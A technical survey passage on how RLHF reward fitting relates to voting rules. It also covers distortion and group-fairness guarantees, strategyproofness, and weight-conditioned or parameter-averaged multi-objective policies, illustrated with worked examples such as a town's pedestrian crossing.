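With more than two outputs, the fitted rewards can rank outputs as a Borda count would. An output's Borda score here is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random output from the comparison set. The two rankings match if developers know these chances exactly and the model can give every output its own reward. Halpern and colleagues trace versions of this result to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and credit Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) with restating it for RLHF.

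At the best fit, each output's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate. An output with a higher reward always has a higher predicted win rate, so ranking outputs by reward gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that designers end up with this voting rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

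This version of the Borda count depends on which outputs the raters happened to compare, unlike Alamdari and colleagues' version. Suppose the comparison set also contains a third output, C.

| Output | Utility to the majority (60%) | Utility to the minority (40%) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |
| C | −4 | 0 | −2.4 |

Nobody ranks C above A or B, but raters choose B over C 99% of the time and A over C only 80% of the time, because the minority doesn't care whether it gets A or C. If raters compare every pair equally often, B wins an average of 73% of its comparisons and A wins 66%, so B now has the highest reward. The change happens to favour the output with the higher average utility, but a different C could have done the opposite.

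The number of similar outputs also affects the ranking. If A and B are equally common in the comparison set, B overtakes A once outputs like C make up more than about 13% of the set. Language models tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so this share may reflect how developers sampled the answers more than what anyone wants. Procaccia and colleagues proposed giving an answer less weight when many others resemble it. Halpern and colleagues explain that this requires choosing how to measure similarity.

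Borda count tends to favour outputs that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them. That can help a minority with strong objections, though critics say it also favours bland answers.

### When everyone agrees and the model doesn't

If every rater prefers one output to another, a reward model should score the preferred output higher. The standard voting rules meet this requirement, called *unanimity*, and so does the Bradley–Terry fit when each output has its own reward. Real reward models calculate rewards from features that many outputs share, so that they can score outputs nobody has rated. Ge and colleagues (2024) proved that when the reward is a weighted sum of these features, Bradley–Terry and a wide family of similar fitting methods can violate unanimity.

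An invented example shows how this happens. Raters judge answers by their detail and humour. For 60% of raters, each unit of detail is worth 2 and each unit of humour is worth −1. The other 40% have these values the other way round. All raters make the same three comparisons and always pick the answer they prefer:

- One answer has 4 more units of detail, and 60% choose it.
- One answer has 1 more unit of humour, and 40% choose it.
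- One answer has 0.1 more units of both, and everyone chooses it.

The best fit gives each unit of detail a weight of about 0.11 and each unit of humour about −0.20. The model therefore scores the third answer below its alternative, although every rater prefers the third answer. The 60% majority for detail comes from a four-unit difference, so it supports only a small weight per unit, while the majority against humour comes from a difference of one unit. The answers in the unanimous comparison differ so little that it barely affects the fit.

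Halpern and colleagues describe the weighted-sum model as a convenient special case, since developers often train the features too, but they report that Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to richer models. These proofs show that failures can occur, but not how often trained reward models fail in practice.

### How far RLHF falls short of the best average

No analysis of the pooled choices can fully fix the problem in the first example. A population in which everybody prefers A by 0.12 units would also choose A 53% of the time. A has the higher average utility in that population, but B does in the original one. The two populations produce the same data, so an algorithm that uses only the data must make the same choice for both.

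Gölz and colleagues therefore measure how bad the resulting choice can be by a method's *distortion*, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the learned policy, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means that the policy always achieves the best average utility, and a distortion of 2 means that it may achieve only half of it. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) had already suggested judging RLHF in a similar way, by considering the worst case for whatever the raters' choices don't reveal.

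When utilities range from 0 to 1, the size of the distortion depends on β, which measures the reliability of raters' choices. The first example fits this scale if 6 units become 1 and β is 6. If each rater's less preferred output has a utility of 0, the average utility is 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, so choosing A gives a ratio of 2.

If each rater makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

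(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

in some population, which is about 3 when β is 6. A method called *Nash learning from human feedback* matches this limit. It looks for a policy whose outputs raters prefer at least as often as those of any rival policy, so it doesn't need to give each output a reward. For RLHF, the worst case is at least about β and at most a multiple of β², as long as the policy is free to move away from its starting point. When the policy has to stay close to its starting point, as it does in practice, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning keeps the lower limit in both settings, but it doesn't help in the two-output example. Raters choose A 53% of the time, so it always produces A as well.

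In their 2026 reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues attribute the exponential growth to a mismatch between the outputs raters compare and the outputs the starting policy tends to produce. They study a version of RLHF that caps the fitted rewards. In a representative case, its distortion grows in proportion to βB, apart from logarithmic factors. B is an upper limit on the natural logarithm of the ratio of an output's frequency in the comparison data to its frequency under the starting policy. If one output is 20 times as common in the data, B has to be at least about 3. When the frequencies match, distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

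The two papers, which share Nika Haghtalab as an author, are compatible. The first shows what can go wrong if developers may draw comparisons from anywhere, and the second shows that the worst failures require a poor match. The second paper's subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", but a loss that grows with β can still be large. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* is more cautious, stating that a mismatch makes some loss unavoidable but that the loss stays relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

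Both papers take average utility as the goal, which requires a common scale. Gölz and colleagues scale everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 and give all raters the same β, which treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preferences. The ratio also depends on where each person's zero is. If the majority's utilities were 1 for A and 2/3 for B, they would make the same choices as before, but the averages would be 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, and the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.33. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), another study of fitting with varied raters, defends average utility with widely accepted axioms. It acknowledges that its utilities describe outcomes that are certain, whereas the theorem behind the defence concerns lotteries.

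### Guarantees for each group

A system can do well on average and still serve some groups badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the lower limit on distortion to every group on a list, such as age groups or users of a particular language. The groups may overlap. The paper's algorithm, GLHF, keeps a lottery over outputs for each group. When a user arrives, it combines the lotteries of the user's groups, shows the user one pair of outputs and updates those lotteries based on the user's choice.

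The method depends on giving different people different outputs. If half of users value only A and the other half value only B, any single lottery gives them half their maximum utility on average. A policy conditioned on each user's group can give everyone the maximum. When almost everyone in a group has the same favourite and the policy can always supply it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

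Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained it on one simulated comparison per person and measured the results with ratings they had set aside. On average, the worst-served group got roughly 93% of what its best fixed lottery would give under GLHF (a distortion of 1.08), compared with 78% under Nash learning (1.28). A second study used ratings of six answers written by a language model, which is weaker evidence about people.

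To be as precise for a group that makes up 1% of the population as for the whole population, the algorithm needs about 100 times as many raters in total. It also can't help when everyone has to share one outcome, as drivers and pedestrians do at a crossing.

### Measuring what each participant gains

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, calculate what a trained model does for each participant. They assume that a participant's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, and write participant n's weights as the list θₙ. For each decision the model will face, α lists the differences between the features of the two options. The model's *impact* is

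ψ = average of α · (chance of choosing the first option − ½).

Participant n's gain, compared with a model that flips a coin for every decision, is the dot product θₙ · ψ. In kidney allocation, for example, the entries of ψ might measure how strongly the model favours younger patients or those who have waited longer. If two models have the same impact ψ, each participant gains equally from both, however different the models are inside.

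In the example with A and B, there is one feature and ψ runs from −½ to ½. A model that always produces A has an impact of ½, so each member of the majority gains 1 and each member of the minority loses 3. Always producing B reverses the signs. A planner can search over impacts instead of model settings. If nobody may lose more than 0.5, the highest average gain comes from producing B 75% of the time. The majority then lose 0.5 each, the minority gain 1.5 each and the average gain is 0.3.

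The calculation is simple because each person's gain is proportional to ψ and the set of possible impacts is convex. Wojtowicz and colleagues also apply it to people's preferences about food donations, language model answers and trolley problems. They assume that someone has already estimated each participant's utilities on a common scale. A planner still has to set the weights and the limits on harm. The gains measure how well the decisions match participants' preferences, so the calculation leaves out a patient who needs a kidney but didn't take part.

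### Learning each party's preferences separately

The pooled fit doesn't record who prefers what, so several methods learn separate rewards and then combine them. In 2022, Bakker and colleagues used welfare functions to train a language model to write statements that people with different views could accept. In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues introduced MaxMin-RLHF, which assumes that raters belong to a few hidden types, learns a reward model for each type and trains the agent to maximize the lowest expected reward across types.

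*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) assumes instead that developers know which party made each comparison. In its example, half the population gives outputs A, B and C utilities of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. Every pooled comparison splits evenly, so a single reward model can't identify B as the compromise. If developers keep the parties separate, both Nash welfare and the minimum rule rank B above A and C. However, choosing A or C with equal probability would give both halves the same average utility as B, so B's advantage matters only if each output has to be acceptable by itself.

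Zhong and colleagues' algorithm estimates all the parties' rewards together. It assumes that a few shared factors explain them, so data from one party improves the estimates for the others. It then calculates the lowest welfare consistent with the data for each policy and picks the policy with the highest result. This guards against policies that look good only because developers have little evidence about them. Zhong and colleagues prove limits on how far the chosen policy can fall below the best one, and they leave others to decide which parties to include and how to weight them.

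The table compares these rules on the original case with two outputs. Each person's less preferred output scores 0, and lotteries are allowed.

| Rule | How often the agent produces A | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit with strong training | 100% | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Minimum, as in MaxMin-RLHF | 75% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Follow a randomly chosen rater | 60% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.68 |
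| Nash welfare, one share per party | 50% | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Highest average | 0% | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |

The pooled fit has the lowest average here, but the other rules differ from each other almost as much as they differ from it. The minimum rule favours A, the majority's favourite, because majority members gain less from their favourite than minority members do from theirs, and so need it more often to do equally well. If Nash welfare counted people instead of parties, the agent would produce A 60% of the time.

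Applying these rules requires knowing how strongly people feel, which one comparison per person can't reveal. If half of all choices go to A, everyone may be indifferent, or the population may be split between two strongly opposed halves. Asking each person twice can help distinguish these cases, because indifferent people will contradict themselves about half the time, while people with strong preferences rarely will. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out which types of rater exist and how common they are. Response times can also indicate how strongly people feel.

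*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that keeps several trade-offs between values instead of merging them. Each person says which of two behaviours they prefer overall and which one better serves each value on a list. The algorithm uses the answers about single values to learn a reward vector that the whole society shares. It uses the overall preferences to sort people into clusters and to learn a set of weights and a policy for each cluster.

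To choose the number of clusters, the algorithm measures how often a cluster's ranking of two behaviours differs from its members' own rankings, then divides this error by the smallest disagreement between any two clusters. A lower ratio is better. Suppose two clusters have an error of 10% and disagree on 40% of pairs, which gives 0.25. Splitting one of them might reduce the error to 8%, but if the two new clusters disagree on only 10% of pairs, the ratio rises to 0.8 and the split isn't worthwhile.

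The researchers tested the method on simulated societies in two environments. The method relies on people nearly agreeing about what each value means and differing only in how much weight they give it. If drivers and pedestrians disagreed about what counts as safe, a shared safety reward would misrepresent at least one group. The method also produces several policies, so a town with one crossing would still have to choose one.

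### Reasons to give false answers

People who know how a system combines their answers may benefit from misreporting their preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 2 units, 40% prefer B by 6, and developers choose the output with the highest average reported preference. If the majority report 5 units instead of 2, A wins by 3 to 2.4 instead of losing by 1.2 to 2.4. Under the minimum rule, which maximises the utility of the worse-off group, people can gain by understating their preferences. If the minority report that B is worth only 2 units to them, the agent produces B half the time instead of a quarter, and their true utility doubles from 1.5 to 3. One person in a large pool has little influence, but an organised group could change the result.

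A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a better outcome, by their own standards, by lying. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this is equivalent to offering each participant a menu of impacts that their own report can't change, then giving them their favourite. Following a randomly chosen participant is strategyproof because a false answer could only make the outcome worse for the person who gave it. Taking a majority vote on each decision separately, where exaggerating has no effect, is also strategyproof.

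This protection lowers average utility. In the table, following a random rater gives an average of 1.68, compared with 2.4 for the best policy. A majority vote always picks A, which gives an average of 1.2. Kleine Buening and colleagues found a similar conflict between honest reporting and collective welfare in RLHF, and showed that rules like the one proposed by Zhong and colleagues need not be strategyproof. They suggest fitting a reward to each rater's comparisons and using the median of the results, which is approximately strategyproof.

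### Who gets to rate

All of these methods combine the preferences of the people developers ask. In the first example, A wins because the people who prefer it make up 60% of raters. If their share fell below about 57%, B would win. A small change in whom developers recruit can therefore reverse the result, even if the preferences of the people affected stay the same.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that stakeholders typically don't label the data themselves. Developers often hire raters through crowdwork platforms. A rater who compares two plans for a crossing may never use the crossing, and one who judges whether an answer is helpful may not think about the people it could harm.

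Raters also bring their own moral views. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) trained a driving agent that was supposed to minimise casualties. With human feedback, the agent's choices matched that rule in only 42.5% of test cases, and in about half of all scenarios it sacrificed itself instead. Without the feedback, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. The study attributes the difference to biases, such as a reluctance to redirect harm towards someone. But accuracy here means agreement with the casualty rule, so the results show that raters disagreed with the rule, not that they were mistaken. If the raters had considered their view carefully, the feedback worked as intended.

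More varied raters would help, but they influence only the decisions that developers put to them. Bachmann and colleagues list earlier points when the public could have a say, including whether to build the system at all, which data to collect and what the training should reward. Many of the people affected won't have the technical knowledge to judge these choices, so the paper suggests public deliberation or representation by civil society groups and regulators. Different groups may also deserve different weights at each stage, and Bachmann and colleagues want those weights set democratically, for instance by a council of citizens with expert advice.

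## One policy that takes the weights as an input

Retraining an agent every time its weights change takes a lot of computation for a large system and is impractical if every user wants a different trade-off. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn the policies for all weightings in advance, so that someone can choose between them while the agent is running.

### The policies that some weighting selects

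A *coverage set* is a set of policies that contains a best policy for every weighting. At the crossing, cars-first and walkers-first form a coverage set because the balanced policy is not best under any weighting.

*Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) gives the example of a guinea pig that can reach one of four stashes of food on each run through a maze. The weights on hay and carrot add up to 1.

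| Location | Hay | Carrot | Best when hay's weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Above 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Below 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Never |

No other location offers at least as much of both foods as location 4. But an animal that went to location 1 a quarter of the time and location 3 the rest of the time would average (0.7, 0.45), so location 4 is not the best choice under any weights.

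Barrett and Narayanan find the coverage set by changing *value iteration*, a standard method that works backwards from later states to earlier ones. The ordinary version keeps one number for each action in each state, the best expected return after taking it:

Q(s, a) = E[r(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ in the next state, s′. The new version keeps a list of return vectors for each action. Instead of taking the maximum, it pools the lists for all the next actions and discards every vector that no weights would select.

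Suppose the maze forks twice, with locations 1 and 4 on the left and 2 and 3 on the right. At the second fork on the left, the program keeps both vectors, because location 4 beats location 1 when hay's weight is below 4/7. At the first fork, it compares all four vectors and drops location 4, which loses to location 3 whenever hay's weight is below 2/3 and to location 1 whenever it is above 4/7. The animal's owner could then enter any weights and get the best route without further learning.

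Updating the lists can take a lot of computation. With n vectors in each list and d rewards, an update can take on the order of n^(2⌊d/2⌋) times as much work as one in ordinary value iteration, where ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d, rounded down. For lists of ten vectors, that is a factor of 10,000 with four rewards and a million with six. Barrett and Narayanan expected five or fewer rewards to be manageable. They also noted that ruling out some weights in advance reduces the work. With the earlier range of 1.2 to 3 drivers' points per pedestrian's point, for example, the coverage set contains only walkers-first.

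### Training one network on many weightings

A *weight-conditioned policy* replaces the lists with a single neural network. The network receives the weights w along with the state and predicts a return vector Q(s, a, w) for each action. The agent takes the action whose predictions have the highest weighted sum. An earlier method gave the weights to a simpler, linear model. Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, developed versions for deep neural networks. In Yang and colleagues' version, the algorithm repeats these steps:

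1. It draws weights at random, such as 0.3 for drivers and 0.7 for pedestrians.
2. It runs an episode with those weights, usually taking the action with the highest weighted prediction and sometimes a random one.
3. It stores each step in a memory, along with the whole reward vector.
4. It draws a batch of stored steps and a new batch of weights, and pairs every step with every weighting.
5. For each pair, it moves the network's prediction towards the reward vector plus the discounted prediction for the best next action under those weights.

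The fourth step lets the network learn about many weightings from the same experience. An hour of traffic run mainly for drivers also includes data on pedestrians' rewards, so the algorithm can calculate that hour's value under any other weights. After training, someone enters the weights and the agent follows them immediately.

Yang and colleagues also changed the fifth step. Suppose that partway through training, the controller's network predicts returns of (2, 9) when drivers' weight is 0.8 and (10, 2) when it is 0.4, which is the wrong way round. An algorithm that uses only the predictions for 0.8 keeps learning from (2, 9), which scores 3.4 at that weight. Yang and colleagues' algorithm also scores the predictions for other weights, and learns from (10, 2) instead because it scores 8.4 at a weight of 0.8.

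They tested this on a branching path with 64 endpoints. Each endpoint has a different mix of six nutrients and is the best choice under some weights. On a measure where 1 means the agent finds every best endpoint and no others, their algorithm scored 0.987, compared with 0.914 without the change. In a version of the video game Super Mario Bros. with five rewards, the algorithm roughly doubled the average weighted return, from 163 to 321, though the results varied widely between runs.

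Abels and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the weights change while the agent is still learning. Their agent drives a cart to mines, collects two kinds of ore and sells them at a base. The weights are the prices of the ores and fuel. For each stored step, the algorithm trains the network on the current weights and on a randomly chosen earlier set of weights, so it learns the new trade-off without forgetting old ones. A second memory keeps whole episodes with varied returns, because recent episodes mostly reflect recent prices.

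The table shows how far the agent's weighted return fell short of the best possible, averaged over the last 250,000 steps. All the methods used the second memory.

| Method | Sudden price changes, far apart | Continual gradual changes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks for different weights | 0.063 | 0.709 |
| One network, trained on current and past weights | 0.068 | 0.064 |
| One network, trained on current weights only | 0.088 | 0.071 |
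| One network, trained on past weights only | 0.102 | 0.149 |
| One network that doesn't receive the weights | 0.207 | 0.319 |

Separate networks did as well as the weight-conditioned network when they had 50,000 steps to learn each set of prices, but failed when prices kept changing. The weight-conditioned network did well in both cases.

### Averaging the parameters of language models

Training a large language model separately for every weighting would cost too much. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) needs only one training run for each reward. It then averages the resulting networks' *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. Engineers often call these weights too, but they are different from the weights on stakeholders' rewards.

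Developers start with one pre-trained model and fine-tune a separate copy on each reward. With two rewards, this produces two specialists with parameters θ₁ and θ₂. When someone asks for a trade-off, the developers build a model with parameters

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. They can try several values of λ on sample prompts and keep the one whose answers the user likes best.

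A model with a single parameter θ shows why averaging the specialists' parameters can work. Suppose reward 1 is −θ² and reward 2 is −(θ − 1)², so the specialists end up at θ = 0 and θ = 1. The averaged model, at 0.5, gets −0.25 on each reward, while choosing a specialist by coin toss gives an average of −0.5 on each. The averaged model is also the best one for equal weights on the rewards. But if reward 1 were −4θ², the best model for equal weights would be at 0.2, so a user who weights the rewards equally shouldn't always mix the specialists equally.

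Rame and colleagues prove that averaging approximately works in a simplified case where the rewards have this curved shape, which is a reasonable approximation when fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly. They require the averaged model to do at least as well on every reward as a lottery between the specialists. With only three policies at the crossing, no averaged controller could meet this condition halfway between cars-first and walkers-first, because an even lottery between those two gives (6, 5.5) and the balanced policy gives only (6, 5).

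Averaging also fails when the networks start from different random parameters. Two networks may learn the same skills but store them in different places. If one network's first unit detects cars and its second detects pedestrians, while the other network has the reverse, averaging leaves two units that each respond to a mixture of both. Researchers have tried reordering the units before averaging, but Rame and colleagues describe the results so far as moderate.

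They tested the method on the language model LLaMA-7b. To write summaries, they fine-tuned one copy for completeness and another for factual accuracy, then compared averages of the two with models trained separately for each weighting of the two goals. They measured how far each set of models fell short of an ideal point, so lower scores are better. On news articles, averaging scored 0.367 and separate training scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. Two training runs did almost as well as many, at least as measured by the reward models.

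Other methods give the weights to the language model itself. *Conditioned Language Policy* (Wang et al., 2024) trains one model to handle many trade-offs. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), this method feeds the reward weights into the model's attention layers, which relate words in a text to one another. Wang and colleagues report that their models Pareto-dominate those from earlier methods. Developers can also run all the specialists and mix their predictions for each next word. This avoids averaging parameters, but every specialist has to run for every word. *LLMdoctor* (2026) uses this method and rewarded soups as comparisons.

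Developers of weight-conditioned models also have to choose which weights to train on. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes that the standard aim is a high average score across randomly drawn weights. A model can achieve this and still perform badly for unusual priorities, so the paper proposes choosing the training weights adversarially instead.

### Four places to combine the objectives

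A network that receives the weights may still not respond to them. In *One Policy, Many Styles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well simulated humanoid robots followed requests about walking style. Five adjustable weights covered energy use, arm swing, foot height, step width and smoothness. The reward for walking in the right direction at the right speed had a fixed weight.

The robots learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO). In this method, a second network, called the *critic*, predicts the return from each state. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the critic predicted. The algorithm makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, but limits how far each update can change their probability. Huang and colleagues combined the objectives at four different points:

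- *Reward.* The algorithm adds the weighted rewards first, then uses one critic and one advantage.
- *Advantage.* Each objective has its own critic, and the algorithm adds the weighted advantages.
- *Loss.* The algorithm applies the limit on changes to each objective separately, then adds the weighted results.
- *Gradient.* The algorithm calculates how to change the network's parameters for each objective, removes the parts that conflict and adds what remains.

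To see how the last method works, suppose objective 1 improves fastest if two parameters change by (1, 0), and objective 2 if they change by (−1, 1). Adding these changes gives (0, 1), which doesn't improve objective 1. The method first removes the part of each change that conflicts with the other, leaving (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). Their sum, (0.5, 1.5), improves both objectives.

After training, the researchers raised one weight at a time from 0.05 to 0.95 and divided the remaining weight equally among the other four styles. In the table, "response" is how much a style's score rose per unit of its own weight, and "side effect" is the average change in the other styles' scores. "Order" is how often a higher weight produced a higher score. "Range" is the share of all possible combinations of scores that the robot matched or beat under at least one of 50 random weightings. Each row averages three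 training runs in one of two simulators.

| Simulator and method | Response | Side effect | Order | Range | Walking task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions, reward | 0.454 | 0.285 | 85% | 0.316 | 0.761 |
| ProtoMotions, advantage | 0.232 | 0.108 | 81% | 0.109 | 0.409 |
| ProtoMotions, loss | 0.225 | 0.112 | 79% | 0.103 | 0.414 |
| ProtoMotions, gradient | 0.233 | 0.114 | 80% | 0.104 | 0.393 |
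| MimicKit, reward | 0.510 | 0.402 | 92% | 0.238 | 0.870 |
| MimicKit, advantage | 0.485 | 0.350 | 94% | 0.298 | 0.865 |
| MimicKit, loss | 0.500 | 0.352 | 94% | 0.290 | 0.858 |

In ProtoMotions, robots responded most strongly to the requested weights when the algorithm combined the rewards first. With the other three methods, they barely responded to the energy and smoothness weights (below 0.05). In MimicKit, all three methods produced similar responses, and combining the objectives later gave a wider range. The responses were nearly equal when the MimicKit robot had to keep changing direction. The robots fell in about 8% of ProtoMotions tests and fewer than 0.4% of MimicKit tests, with little difference between methods, though the simulators define a fall differently. Huang and colleagues conclude that no method is best overall.

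They see the smaller side effects of later combination as a sign of more precise control. But the weights add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others, and a robot that follows its instructions should then show less of the other styles. Small side effects can therefore mean that the robot isn't responding to part of the request. The ratio of response to side effect partly corrects for this, and it is still higher for later combination in both simulators.

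Huang and colleagues suggest that adding the rewards first discards information that could distinguish the objectives, but this doesn't fully explain the gap in ProtoMotions. With accurate critics, adding the rewards first gives the same advantage as adding the separate advantages, so the difference between these two methods probably comes from errors in the critics or details of the training code.

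### Smooth control and the number of objectives

The response scores can't show whether behaviour changes smoothly. Because the test weights are evenly spaced, the average response depends only on the scores at the two ends, so a controller that switches once from worst to best scores the same as one that improves steadily. In Huang and colleagues' graphs, raising the energy weight above about 0.4 made little further difference with any method in ProtoMotions.

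Giving the weights to the network doesn't remove jumps like the one at the crossing, because a perfectly trained controller still maximizes the same weighted sum. Jumps also make training harder. Yang and colleagues found that many separate best policies made their training objective uneven, so they gradually blended in a second objective. If the town wants smoother control, it could use a different input, such as the probability of cars-first in a lottery. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* uses an input that sets how sensitive a language model is to risk.

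The number of possible trade-offs grows quickly with the number of objectives. If each weight is a multiple of 0.1 and the weights add up to 1, there are 11 combinations for two objectives, 3,003 for six and 92,378 for ten. A network doesn't need to train on all of them, but it has to generalize across larger gaps between the ones it does train on. The number of distinct best policies matters too. With six rewards in both cases, Yang and colleagues' agent was close to optimal with 32 endpoints but did worse with 128.

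Huang and colleagues also ran a driving test with nine adjustable objectives, in which the weights had almost no effect. The response was 0.026 when the algorithm combined advantages and below 0.003 with the other two methods, whose side effects were more than seven times larger than the response. The test differed from the walking ones in other ways, so the number of objectives may not be the cause. Still, weight-conditioned control has worked well mainly with two to six objectives. Vamplew and colleagues point out that one well-known theory of human values would need ten objectives, and they see parameter averaging as the kind of innovation that larger problems may require.

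### Who sets the input

Rame and colleagues argue that choosing the trade-off after training is fairer and more transparent than leaving it to engineers. This works best when each person's choice affects only that person. In the earlier two-output example, 60% of people preferred A by 2 units and 40% preferred B by 6. If each person can choose their own output, average utility is 3.6, compared with 2.4 for the best shared policy. Since everyone gets the output they prefer, nobody has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

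Everyone at the crossing has to share the same lights. A driver would set the drivers' weight to 1, and a pedestrian would set it to 0. If 60% of the town's residents are drivers and the town averages everyone's choices, the weight is 0.6. At that weight, the controller still runs cars-first and gives pedestrians their lowest return, exactly as if drivers had chosen alone. If pedestrians' returns were recorded in half-points, the same weight would produce walkers-first.

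Vamplew and colleagues distinguish between adjusting a system for its current user and taking account of everyone it affects. For the second, they suggest stakeholders could choose from the learned policies through consultation or a vote, though this takes time and has the usual problems of voting. A weight-conditioned policy lets the town test different weights before it chooses, but the council still has to decide whose choice counts and by how much.

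Many systems fall between these two cases. Someone who asks a language model for a shorter summary affects only themselves, but someone who lowers the weight on harmlessness may put other people at risk. A developer can let users choose the summary length freely but limit how far they can lower the harmlessness weight. This limit sets a minimum weight on the interests of people who never get to use the controls.

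## When the trade-off should change with the situation

A town that has agreed on how to weight drivers and pedestrians may still want different crossing policies at noon and at midnight. Few people walk at midnight, so stopping traffic for them delays drivers for little benefit. A controller that takes the time of day as an input can adjust for this without new weights. But the same change in behaviour could also result from a change in who uses the crossing, or in how much the town cares about each group.

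### A family of environments

The usual model is the *contextual Markov decision process*. Koprulu and Topcu (2023), in *Reward-Machine-Guided, Self-Paced Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a function that assigns an ordinary Markov decision process to each context c:

M(c) = (S, A, P_c, R_c, φ_c, γ).

All contexts share the same states S and actions A, but the transition probabilities P_c, rewards R_c and starting-state probabilities φ_c can differ. The agent looks for a policy π(a | s, c) with the highest expected return, averaged over the contexts it will face. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) replaces the single reward with a reward vector, so each context can have its own Pareto front.

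These definitions keep the context fixed for a whole episode. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (Padakandla, 2020) also covers environments that change while the agent is running, such as a junction where traffic flow depends on the time of day and on special events.

At the crossing, a new context could involve any of these changes:

- *The environment changes.* Fewer people walk at night, so each policy does less for pedestrians as a group.
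- *The people present change.* A tram line opens, and its passengers need their own entry in the reward vector.
- *The right weights change.* The council decides to favour pedestrians more during the school term, although the traffic is the same as before.

*BECON* (2026) separates changes in priorities from changes in the environment. In its model, the weights and the cost budget can drift while the transition probabilities, rewards and costs stay fixed. The agent therefore has to work out the current priorities but doesn't have to relearn how its actions affect the environment.

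The agent's behaviour may not reveal which kind of change has happened. Dividing pedestrians' rewards by four has the same effect on a weighted sum as cutting their weight from 0.6 to 0.15. The first change means pedestrians have less to gain from the lights, while the second means someone has decided that pedestrians should count for less.

### The crossing at night

Suppose a quarter as many people walk at night as during the day, so pedestrians' returns fall to a quarter of their daytime level under every policy. Drivers' returns stay the same. The weights are 0.4 for drivers and 0.6 for pedestrians, day and night.

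| Policy | Returns by day | Weighted sum by day | Returns at night | Weighted sum at night | Night sum after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars-first | (10, 2) | 5.2 | (10, 0.5) | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| Walkers-first | (2, 9) | 6.2 | (2, 2.25) | 2.15 | 0.6 |
| Balanced | (6, 5) | 5.4 | (6, 1.25) | 3.15 | 0.46 |

With fixed weights, the controller runs walkers-first by day and cars-first at night, but only if it can tell day from night. If it can't, and half its hours are at night, cars-first has the highest average score, 4.75, so pedestrians get their lowest return during the day as well as at night.

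The last column rescales each group's returns to run from 0 to 1 within the night context. Walkers-first wins at night too. As before, rescaling removes differences in how much is at stake, so the fall in pedestrians' returns at night has no effect. The designer can avoid this by rescaling once, over the full range of returns from both contexts. The controller then chooses walkers-first by day and cars-first at night, as it did with the original numbers.

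Whether cars-first is the right policy at night depends on why the pedestrians' returns fell. If there are fewer pedestrians and each wait is as bad as before, the lower total reflects the smaller number of people. But standing alone at a dark kerb may be frightening or dangerous. A wait at night would have to count for just over three times as much as a wait by day for the controller to choose walkers-first again. A town that believes night waits are that much worse should raise the reward for sparing pedestrians a wait at night, because the fixed weights don't account for the difference.

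### Teaching an agent what matters when

If the agent can observe the context, its designer can add the context to the state, alongside any weights the network already receives. The agent then learns one policy for a single larger environment. The rewards still have to reflect how each situation changes what matters, which would be hard to specify in advance for every situation.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, teach this to robots by asking two kinds of question. Their example is a robot arm that should keep away from a hot stove but can pass over a cold one. Its owner values safety equally in both cases, but distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot. The method therefore learns in two stages:

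1. It learns how the situation affects each *feature*, a measurement such as distance from the stove. People compare two situations and say in which one the robot respects that feature better, or that there is no difference. From the answers, a small network learns a *calibrated feature*, which adjusts the raw measurement to the situation. With a cold stove, every distance should get the same value.
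2. It learns the trade-off between features. People say which of two situations they prefer overall, and the method fits a weighted sum of the calibrated features.

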